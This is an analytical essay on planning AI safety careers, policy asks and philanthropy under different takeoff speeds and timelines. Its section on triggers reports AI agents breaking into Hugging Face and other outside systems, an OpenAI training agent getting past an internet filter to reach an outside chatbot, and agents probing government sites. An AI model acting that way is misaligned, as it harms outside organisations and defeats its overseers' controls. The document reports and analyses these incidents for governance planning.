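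To be worthwhile, a long path must multiply a person's usefulness by at least 1 divided by the chance that it finishes in time. A five-year doctorate that starts now ends in late 2031. The earlier table of dates and speeds gives a 35% chance that AI can automate AI research by the end of 2029 and another 35% chance that this happens from 2030 to 2035. Spreading the second 35% evenly over six years leaves about a 53% chance that takeoff has not begun when the doctorate ends, so the doctorate would have to make the graduate about 1.9 times as useful (1 ÷ 0.53). Counting slow takeoffs that have begun but are still under way adds about nine percentage points to that chance and lowers the required multiple to 1.6. This calculation ignores the research a student does during the doctorate and the work they could have done in a job instead.

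### Workers and funders

In their Forethought note on timelines, Taylor and MacAskill encourage people who can do skilled work immediately to focus on short timelines, and funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. This advice only partly applies to takeoff speed.

For workers, they argue that the field lacks skilled people more than money when time is short. There is some evidence of that shortage now. According to Todd, METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff to start one or two a quarter, so it would need about four to seven years to start them all. But today's experienced researchers will stay scarce only if takeoff comes before others can train, and a fast takeoff in 2040 would leave more than a decade for that. The advice to workers therefore holds for takeoffs that are both early and fast, which account for 17 of the 38 percentage points of probability given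 to fast takeoff. It is weaker for the other 21 points, where a fast takeoff comes later.

The case for funders depends more directly on takeoff speed, because it relies partly on funders having time to hire AI workers. That argument would hold even if takeoff began in 2028. It is strongest for an intermediate takeoff, as is the case for a reserve to buy AI labor.

So it's reasonable for experienced workers to lean toward early, fast takeoffs and for funders to lean toward intermediate ones. But funders can't follow this too strictly, because independent labs that work on early, fast takeoffs need money for salaries now. If every funder saved its money for 2035, only the AI companies could employ the people doing that work.

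### The dispute over long training

In the May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd described three scenarios: AI companies build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, bottlenecks delay it to the early 2030s, or progress stalls, perhaps for decades. These scenarios describe timelines, not takeoff speeds. Some people argue for acting as if the shortest timeline is true, because the world would be least prepared and each person's work would matter most. Todd objects that a student who has just started college may not have graduated by 2029, and that someone who had spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate.

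He concludes that people should plan for a date somewhat later than the shortest forecast. Established people, who have less to gain from further training, can focus on the short scenarios, and younger people should usually focus on the medium ones.

There is about a 30% chance that takeoff won't have begun in ten years. If the field's total effort grows by 10% to 25% a year, as the effective altruism community has, it will be 2.6 to 9.3 times as large by then, and each person's work will count for correspondingly less under the logarithmic rule. A tenfold gain in influence therefore gives the official between 0.3 and 1.2 times the expected impact of a newcomer today (10 × 0.3 ÷ 9.3 and 10 × 0.3 ÷ 2.6), while a hundredfold gain gives between 3 and 12 times. Climbing the ladder is therefore a good bet only for people with a realistic chance of reaching the top.

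Ord defends long projects more strongly. In his Forethought essay on timelines, he says people working on AI are probably underrating doctorates, major career changes, rising within a large organization and training students. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

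He is optimistic partly because he uses a later milestone, AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of technological progress. The 53% above is based on the arrival of automated AI research. But he is right that some long projects grow in ways that a calculation for one person leaves out. He and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to persuade people to give to charity, and more than 10,000 have since joined.

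Taylor and MacAskill add that people can't always postpone work aimed at long timelines without losing something. A field that stops training students in 2027 will have few senior researchers in 2037.

Doctorates have drawbacks besides the time they take. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* warns that students may wait years to learn whether a project worked, often while working alone and seeing a supervisor once a week. It also argues that credentials matter little in machine learning and AI safety. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* partly disagrees, saying that credentials matter more for the most competitive jobs, but it suggests that a doctorate is sometimes worth starting and not finishing. The option to leave after two years for a job at a lab makes a doctorate a better hedge than its five-year length suggests.

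*Planning 80,000 hours at the plausible end of the world* describes the problem from the perspective of someone starting a career. Its author speaks Chinese, which could help with international coordination, but has little evidence yet of being good at anything else. Short timelines favor skills that are useful immediately, while medium timelines favor building foundations. For someone in that position, a few months of trial projects would probably help more than a better forecast of timelines.

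80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* shows how much the answer depends on the person. Strong software engineers can apply for research jobs now, even without a background in machine learning. Someone who could get into a top-ten doctoral program in machine learning would be on track to lead research. The engineer would gain little from five more years of study, but the future research lead might easily clear the 1.9 hurdle.

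### Choosing, and when to switch

1. Write down what you could produce in a fast takeoff and in a longer one, first as a specialist in each and then as a generalist.
2. Ask two or three people who hire in the field which scenario they can't find staff for.
3. Add your output in the scenario you would train for to your output in the other one. If the total is more than twice a generalist's output, specialize in the scenario that is short of people, even if it is the less likely one. Otherwise, build skills that work in both.
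4. Check that the path pays off in time, by comparing how much it would increase your usefulness with 1 divided by the chance that it finishes before takeoff.
5. Keep enough savings to survive being wrong, and set a date to review the choice.

At each review, a specialist decides whether to retrain. Suppose they now see a 70% chance of the other kind of takeoff. Staying in their current specialty produces an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1 units. Retraining produces 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9 units if it takes no time, and proportionally less if it takes up some of their remaining working time. Retraining is worthwhile only if at least 65% of that time is left afterwards (5.1 ÷ 7.9).

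| Probability of the other scenario | Longest retraining worth doing, as a share of the time left |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 19% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 100% | 70% |

At 70%, someone with three years left could spend about a year retraining, and someone with nine months left about three months. 80,000 Hours promotes a guide to moving into AI safety in three months, so retraining might just be feasible even with nine months left, if employers still have time to hire and supervise newcomers.

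People should review their choice before the planned date if AI takes over the main task in their specialty, or if employers in that specialty turn away good applicants while jobs aimed at the other scenario stay open. Evidence that AI is doing more than half of a leading company's research is a reason to leave any path that is still years from producing results. A new forecast that takeoff will start sooner may also be a reason to leave such a path, but it is a weak reason to move from slow-takeoff work to fast-takeoff work.

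Colleagues will often see the same signs on the same day, so before switching, a specialist should ask whether anyone else will stay to do the old work. If nobody will, staying may be more useful, even for someone who has changed their mind about the forecast.

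## Balancing policy proposals for sudden and gradual takeoff

Advocates can also get legislators to listen to only a few requests a year, and a failed request can make the next one harder. Most policy asks, the specific measures advocates want from a government or company, suit one speed of takeoff better than another. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, warns that some proposals look great at first but fail when he traces their effects through a concrete scenario.

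### What each proposal assumes

Because a fast takeoff leaves no time to make new rules, the asks that suit it are decisions made in advance.

A standing trigger sets in advance what will happen if a specified event occurs. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett) proposes one for the whole industry. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain kinds of research, the other developers pause too, and work restarts only when safeguards are adequate. Company safety policies contain a weaker version, which *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes as conditional red lines. These are capability levels at which a company must strengthen its security or safety measures.

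Embedded evaluators, who have an employee's access inside a company, could report a hidden takeoff even if its managers kept quiet. Emergency powers let officials block or withdraw a model without passing a new law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for such a power in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under his proposal, outside testers would check models for cyberattack and biological weapons skills, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up those dangers. A government agency could then stop a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Amodei had previously settled for transparency rules, but changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, disrupted cybersecurity worldwide.

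A prepared pause is a plan for slowing down that a government can carry out quickly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four designs:

- Companies use all their computing to serve customers, which stops the training of better models.
- Companies spend at least 70% of their computing on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish.
- Companies may use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
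- Outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government caps it at, say, 1% a month.

According to the project, the US government could impose some form of slowdown today with almost no preparation. The cap on risk needs the most preparation, because competent assessors have to exist first.

The policies that suit a slow takeoff correct mistakes after people have seen them. Liability law makes a company pay for harm, but only after somebody has suffered it, sued and won. Auditors look for changes from one year to the next. Standards bodies write down practices that engineers have already found to work. Sector regulators, such as those for medical devices or lending, need to watch AI being used in their industry. None of this could achieve much in a nine-month takeoff. Liability is also a weak deterrent against permanent loss of control over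 AI, since there might be no court left to award damages.

Reporting rules, whistleblower protection and expert government staff are useful in both fast and slow takeoffs. If companies publish how far they have automated their research, as Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes, the figures could trigger a response in a fast takeoff and help regulators write better rules in a slow one. Whistleblower protection would help because employees may be the only witnesses to a fast takeoff and could give evidence in court in a slow one. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. This would prepare the government for a slow takeoff at little expense, but in a fast one officials would also need powers they could use within a week.

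Some policy proposals are useless until others are in place. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for institutions that can evaluate frontier AI, and holds that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint lists obligations that have unstated prerequisites and must be put in place in sequence. Severe-risk tests, comparable company reports, outside audits and rules for government purchasing all need something else to exist first. The blueprint also gives its federal evaluator no power to block a release.

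### The lead-time test

The lead-time test compares the date when a measure starts working with the dates when takeoff might begin and end. To help in a fast takeoff, a measure has to be working before takeoff begins, but in a longer one it can still help if it starts working before the end.

The table applies the test using the earlier probabilities for date and speed. It treats all start dates within a period as equally likely and interpolates the length of intermediate takeoffs with the method used for Davidson's forecast.

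| Measure | In force from | Fast takeoffs that have not begun | Intermediate takeoffs that are not over | Slow takeoffs that are not over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | September 29, 2026 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| EU high-risk duties, first group | December 2, 2027 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| EU high-risk duties, second group | August 2, 2028 | 76% | 99% | 100% |
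| Four-year licensing law, begun in January 2027 | January 2031 | 50% | 81% | 100% |

The RAISE Act does well on timing, given the start date reported in Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which gives officials information they could use at any takeoff speed. It doesn't let them stop a training run. A law can also be in force for years before it works properly. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, an incident-reporting law that Congress passed in 2022 still lacked a settled definition this June.

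Illinois' SB 315 is a similar transparency bill. For each year such a measure is delayed past January 2027, about 15% of fast takeoffs would begin without it, at least until 2030. But California and New York already require much of the same disclosure, so a delay in Illinois would make little difference. The Illinois bill would matter more if a court struck down another state's law, but it wouldn't help if Congress overrode all these state laws.

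The European Union's high-risk duties cover uses of AI such as hiring and medical devices. Legislators originally set August 2026 for the first group, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports the new, later dates. These duties would barely affect a company using AI to improve AI internally, so the delay would do less harm in a fast takeoff than it appears to. The duties suit a slow takeoff, where the delay causes no loss under the test. People rejected by a biased hiring system in the meantime are still harmed, but that harm doesn't depend on takeoff speed.

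The White House accord came early enough to help in a sudden takeoff, but it is not enforceable. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised President Trump internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, which the Associated Press described as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). If takeoff began next year, an auditor could still usefully document what happened, but nobody could make a company act on the findings.

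So a measure has to take effect in time, apply to systems that companies use internally, and bind those who don't want to comply. Of these five, only the licensing law might meet the last two conditions, and half of fast takeoffs would have begun before it took effect.

### Triggers under pressure

Anthropic had one of the industry's best-known standing triggers, a pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. There is a serious argument for this change, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But competitors are most likely to be close behind when everyone is racing, which is when a trigger is most needed. An industry-wide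 trigger avoids this problem because rivals pause too.

The companies did pause that summer, after their agents had broken into outside systems. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13. OpenAI found out on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says it paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic says it halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

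In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

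These pauses are good evidence that companies will stop profitable work after a visible failure, but weaker evidence about takeoff. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart, and a two-week pause would be only about 8% of a six-month takeoff. A sudden jump in research ability also might not cause a break-in that would alert anyone. A proposal for a standing trigger should therefore name an outsider who confirms that the event has happened, an official who can order the pause, and the evidence that would end it. The trigger should apply to every leading company at once.

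### Asking for a slower takeoff

Other proposals aim to change the speed of takeoff. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to the think tank Institute for Progress, the letter claims that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good way to address them. The letter asks for the ability to slow AI development, so people who disagree about when to use that ability can all support it. But without a rule for using it, the option may go unused. It would also take time to build, since the Institute for Progress wants the United States and China to prepare ways of verifying each other's restraint.

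In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for companies to improve AI more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express). His plan starts with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted on its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

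The later steps are harder. Evaluators can start within weeks. Amodei concedes that some agreements between companies are legally difficult and need government support, and Trump has refused to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. If takeoff starts in 2028, only the evaluators are likely to be in place.

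Critics also doubt the companies' motives, since Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and the industry keeps investing in stronger systems. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* adds that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the full plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would protect people from misuse of the newest models, but it would also widen the gap between what companies have and what outsiders can see, making a fast takeoff easier to miss.

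In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that AI has no fixed probability of disaster, because the danger depends on how people build and govern it. He is right that the odds can change, but a funder still has to ask how much a particular campaign would change them.

An agreement with China might also not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from copying. If both stop, their computing power keeps growing, so the longer the agreement lasts, the faster a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months. In Gan's example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.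 If monitoring costs twice as much, they have no reason to start. The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for a five-year pause, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or other help, such as verified safety research by both sides.

Some people would accept an earlier takeoff if it were also slower. Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that short timelines and a slow takeoff are the safest combination. AI companies may find it easier to coordinate now than later, and an earlier takeoff would leave less time for unused computing power to build up and drive a sudden jump. The argument also depends on the assumption that time during takeoff is more useful than time before it, because people can study real systems and governments often act only on problems they can see.

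Such a trade makes sense only if the time gained during takeoff is worth more than the time lost before it. If a month during takeoff is worth three months before it, bringing takeoff forward by six months is worthwhile only if it also lengthens takeoff by more than two months. Nobody has shown that it would do so. Takeoff speed may depend mostly on the technology, in which case the world would lose six months and gain nothing in return. AI companies also have commercial reasons to favor arguments for moving quickly.

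### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a more careful argument for a similar plan. He asks what would be best for people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes safe superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 years by curing disease and aging. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97% (1 − 40 ÷ 1,400).

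Waiting to deploy AGI can make deployment safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that safety research makes moderate progress before AGI exists and very rapid progress in the first weeks or months afterward, when researchers can test the actual system, then stays fast for about another year before slowing down. For many of the inputs he tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If tests during the pause keep going well, full deployment should come sooner.

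Bostrom's plan would start takeoff sooner but make it last longer, perhaps moving it from fast to intermediate. His results depend on counting only people alive today, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Anyone who gives those generations much weight would accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in extinction risk.

Hurrying is also easier than pausing in practice. Companies already have strong reasons to hurry, while a pause needs someone with the power and the will to impose it when the system is most valuable. After Anthropic's change in February, advocates should assume that a company will pause voluntarily only if its rivals do. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support particular policies. Advocates who like his plan should secure the power to pause before they support any acceleration.

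### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

Governments that slow their companies usually want to promise that the danger will stay below some level and that the delay won't let a rival overtake them. Gan shows that both promises depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

In Gan's example, takeoff can last at most 30 months, including 12 months of permitted delay, and the whole industry's risk of catastrophe can be at most about 5% a month. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. If a company spent all its computing on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at his central guess, or 17.2 months in total. If research is less than 57% as productive as he guesses (17.2 ÷ 30), no rule can meet both the time limit and the risk cap.

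One policy comes close to this limit. The company does only safety research for the first 12 months, then carries out the development it would have done at full speed. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development uses 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and safety research gets the rest. The company keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as guessed. At that level the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers would get no service for 30 months, which most companies and many governments would resist.

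In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause for safety research works best at the very start of takeoff, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Waiting helps only if later models make safety research more productive and early findings go out of date, which is closer to Bostrom's picture. Even if research becomes three times as productive and half the early knowledge is lost, waiting about nine months lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%. The AI Futures Project instead prefers to slow the last part of takeoff, when smarter AI systems could help with alignment. Under both views, the power to pause must be in place before takeoff begins.

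Slowing down can also backfire. If safety research achieves nothing, a slower company spends more time with dangerous systems. In that case, limiting AI research to 7.7% of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, and making researchers use 21-month-old models raises it by about 17. A pause at the start still lowers the chance by about 5 points, because computing power keeps growing and the company then passes through the dangerous stage faster. A pause after about month 13 of takeoff raises the chance.

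A government can therefore fix how companies divide their computing and know how long the delay will be but not how much danger will remain, or it can cap the danger and accept that the delay may grow. At half the guessed productivity the cap takes 25 months, and at a quarter it takes 52. These numbers depend on guesses about a process nobody has seen, and the model assumes that assessors can measure the danger and that companies obey. It also leaves out rivals' reactions. When Gan adds a racing follower in his paper on agreements, capping one country's risk makes that country less likely to cause a catastrophe but makes a catastrophe more likely worldwide, because the leader slows down just when the follower can draw level. Minimum shares of computing for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly and avoid much of this problem.

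### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the forecast behind emergency measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new methods slowly even when the methods improve quickly. They want governments to build resilience by preparing in advance to limit the damage from harm, for example with stronger cybersecurity and institutions that can recover from mistakes. They oppose policies that restrict powerful AI to a few organizations, because these concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few systems.

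This conflicts with some of the proposals for a fast takeoff. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an agency that can block models could keep useful tools from the people who defend hospitals and power grids for decades. If they are wrong about speed, most of those defenses will still be unfinished when takeoff ends. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to gather evidence about AI's failures and gain technical expertise, so the two camps could cooperate on the proposals that work at any speed.

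The conflict is smaller for measures that have little effect unless takeoff is fast. A standing trigger that never fires costs little more than the monitoring. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for its nine-month rule, because a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one if progress is slow. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly therefore have less reason to oppose the rule. By contrast, a 70% minimum for customers affects companies immediately, whatever the speed of takeoff.

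Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about power still applies to an emergency power that has not been triggered, because a government can misuse it. The AI Futures Project accepts that caps based on assessors' judgments would make it easier to punish a company the government dislikes. Limits on computing that apply equally to every leading company are harder to abuse. An advocate who wants support from both camps could combine such a limit with a published trigger and an automatic end date.

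### What a failed ask costs

Advocates lose credibility if they demand a pause and no danger appears. Bostrom lists this among the ways a campaign can backfire, along with a pause that comes too early and makes people less willing to pause again.

Suppose a government would act on a first warning 60% of the time, but only 30% of the time after a false alarm. If advocates stay quiet about a real danger, they lose the 60% chance of a response. If they raise a false alarm, the chance of a response to a later, real danger falls by 30 percentage points. They should speak up if they think a worrying sign is more than one-third likely to be real (0.6 × 1/3 = 0.3 × 2/3). The numbers are invented, but they show that a warning can be worthwhile even when it is probably wrong. Advocates can also limit the damage from a false alarm by asking for a short pause with a stated test for ending it.

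Rules that come too early can be hard to fix. Bostrom worries that box-ticking would crowd out real work on risk. The EU's postponement shows that legislators can change a date before a rule applies, but companies that have paid to comply may oppose improving the rule. Thresholds also become outdated. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare, and startups say they face extra burdens anyway. In the takeoff Byrnes expects, a small team with a new kind of AI could reach superintelligence without meeting the revenue threshold. A law that lets an expert agency revise its thresholds every year would be safer than one that sets them permanently.

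The money behind these campaigns may be poorly spread. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that a handful of groups receive most of the money for AI safety policy in Washington and use similar tactics. His example is the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strongest state rules on frontier AI into federal law and funded the government's AI testing center. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the draft and admits his bias. He doesn't think it would have passed, but he worries that other politicians will now avoid proposing compromises.

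Anthropic also accepts some federal override of state law in exchange for safety rules. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would limit the override to the safety functions that the federal law covers and leave child safety and consumer protection to the states.

Leicht thinks the groups expect a better deal later, as the public grows more concerned. Waiting is partly a bet on timelines. Under the earlier probabilities, 88% of takeoffs would begin after a law that took effect in January 2028, and 65% after one that took effect in January 2030. The later law would have to be about 1.4 times as good to justify the wait, or 1.5 times for fast takeoffs alone. It might well be that much better, especially if the early deal overrode strong state laws. But if every group waits, none will negotiate the early deal. Donors who think takeoff could come before 2030 have good reason to fund at least one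 credible group that would negotiate it.

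## Finding bets that would fail together

A funder can divide money sensibly among fast, intermediate and slow takeoffs and still lose most of it if the grants share an assumption that proves wrong. Suppose the funder makes 20 grants, each with a 50% chance of success. If the grants succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 20 fail is about one in a million. Now suppose the grants can succeed only if AI companies keep letting outsiders test their newest models. If there is a 60% chance that companies will, and each grant then has a five-in-six chance of success, the funder still expects ten successes, but there is a 40% chance that every grant fails.

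Correlated bets like these also do less good on average when each additional success adds less good than the last. If four times as many successes do only twice as much good, the 20 correlated grants do about 22% less expected good than the 20 independent ones. Grants usually become correlated because they share a funder, because their funders rely on the same forecasts and advisers, or because their money comes from shares in AI companies.

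### One funder behind many grantees

One 2026 estimate is that donors will give AI safety nonprofits about $1.6 billion this year, including about $1.2 billion through Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's staff expected about $1 billion of this year's AI grants to come from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

| Funder | Latest figure | Compared with $1.6 billion |
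|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $1.2 billion in 2026 | 75% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview and all other donors | About $400 million in 2026 | 25% |
| UK government's Alignment Project | £27 million in total, about $36 million | 2%, on top of the $1.6 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | About a quarter of OpenAI, worth roughly $220 billion earlier this year | 1% of the stake would be $2.2 billion |
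| Anthropic staff | About $23 billion in pledged shares | Most staff can't sell or give the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview share their quarter of the funding with every other donor, so neither can be more than a third the size of Coefficient Giving. Longview had six AI grantmakers at the start of the year. Governments also pay the staff of their own institutes, so their real share is larger than the table shows.

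Competition regulators measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding the results. If Coefficient Giving supplies 75% of the money and ten other funders supply 2.5% each, the sum is about 0.57. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the equivalent number of equal-sized funders, about 1.8, so the money is more concentrated than if two equal funders supplied all of it.

In early 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that Good Ventures provided over 50% of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and he reported that many organizations got about 80% of their budgets from it. He also said it had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and many think tanks outside the United States. Such decisions have little to do with takeoff speed, so groups preparing for fast and slow takeoffs could lose their funding at the same time.

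The dependence extends to groups that check the AI companies. Redwood Research, one of the two main groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that this kind of infrastructure clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

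### Shared forecasts and advisers

Counting funders makes the field look more independent than it is. Coefficient Giving also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which have billions of dollars to give. It is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, according to that organization's *Grantmaking for AI safety*, and it also funds Epoch AI, whose data many forecasters use. So a graduate choosing a career, a new donor asking where to give and a grantmaker reading about AI trends may all be relying on people the same foundation pays. Any mistake in the advice would spread widely, though the shared funding doesn't make the advice wrong.

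New donors could make bets more likely to fail together, because a few advisers with the same view of takeoff could steer hundreds of donors who never speak to each other. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a nonprofit that funds research on wild animal welfare, has met a couple of Anthropic employees but thinks his contacts with the advisers who plan donors' giving may matter more (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

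METR's November report on AI research had this kind of effect. Kokotajlo sounded more urgent afterwards, and so did Christiano, who spoke of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", according to Mowshowitz. They were right to change their views if METR's measurements are sound, but an error in those measurements would lead funders to shift their grants in the wrong direction together.

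Making more grants does little about this. A standard formula in statistics gives the number of independent bets that a set of n equally correlated bets is worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is the correlation between any two grants, 100 grants are worth about 9 independent ones at ρ = 0.1 and about 3 at ρ = 0.3. *most donors get risk wrong* advises donors to put their risky money into funds that make enough grants to survive a high failure rate. This works when the grants fail for separate reasons, such as a founder quitting or an experiment going badly, but much less well when they all depend on the same forecast.

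Before averaging advisers' takeoff probabilities, a funder can ask each adviser what evidence they relied on. If four out of five cite the same METR measurements, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion.

### Wealth tied to AI companies

Forbes India reported that late last year Moskovitz had a personal fortune of about $11 billion, Good Ventures held about $10 billion, and he and Tuna had more in donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which donors recommend grants). Neither they nor their foundation owned any of OpenAI. Their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025, was already in a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said they moved it there so that any large gain would go back into philanthropy, and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

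That stake has since grown in value. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at around $350 billion by early December, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). They valued it at about $1.5 trillion when it listed this November. The stake would now be worth about $4 billion or $2 billion, depending on whether the $500 million estimate used the September or the December valuation, before allowing for new shares Anthropic has issued. That is 9% to 16% of the couple's known wealth, if the rest has kept its value. Their exposure is higher if they still own many shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, which also develops AI.

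Most of the new money depends entirely on one AI company, Anthropic. It sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $87.64 on November 23 (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The table uses these figures and adds what an 80% fall in the share price would do.

| Source of giving | Value at $87.64 a share | After an 80% fall | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
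| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns | $74 billion | $15 billion | No timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by staff, plus the company's match | $70 billion | $14 billion | After a lockup of up to 180 days |
| Pledges by the seven cofounders | $118 billion | $24 billion | After a lockup of up to 365 days, with some shares earlier |

The first two sources together lost about $12 billion in value between November 19 and November 23, ten times what Coefficient Giving directs to AI safety in a year. Anthropic's cofounders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, but the promise is not legally binding. The company counts roughly 20% of its shares as dedicated to the public good, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

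Only part of this will reach AI safety. Anthropic has suggested that its fund might give large sums to traditional charities or directly to particular groups of people, and its employees may favor global health or animal welfare. One rough 2026 estimate is that the cofounders will spend about 17% of their wealth on good AI safety work. At the listing price that would be about $24 billion, 20 times Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants this year. The field could soon have many more funders but depend much more on a single company's share price.

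OpenAI's wealth is harder to turn into cash because the company has postponed its own listing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday*. Berger's projection that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list this year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. If so, a crash in AI shares, whatever its cause, would leave the groups that look for dangers short of money.

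### How likely a crash is

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading companies will lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He wrote the questions in October and collected comments from about five people. One of them, who is generally optimistic about AI companies, thought the chance was "not that low" and would have guessed higher than the 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed to AI.

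These few opinions predate the listing and don't seem to be based on any published forecast of such a crash. Investors have been nervous, though. By the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the Nasdaq stock index had fallen more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

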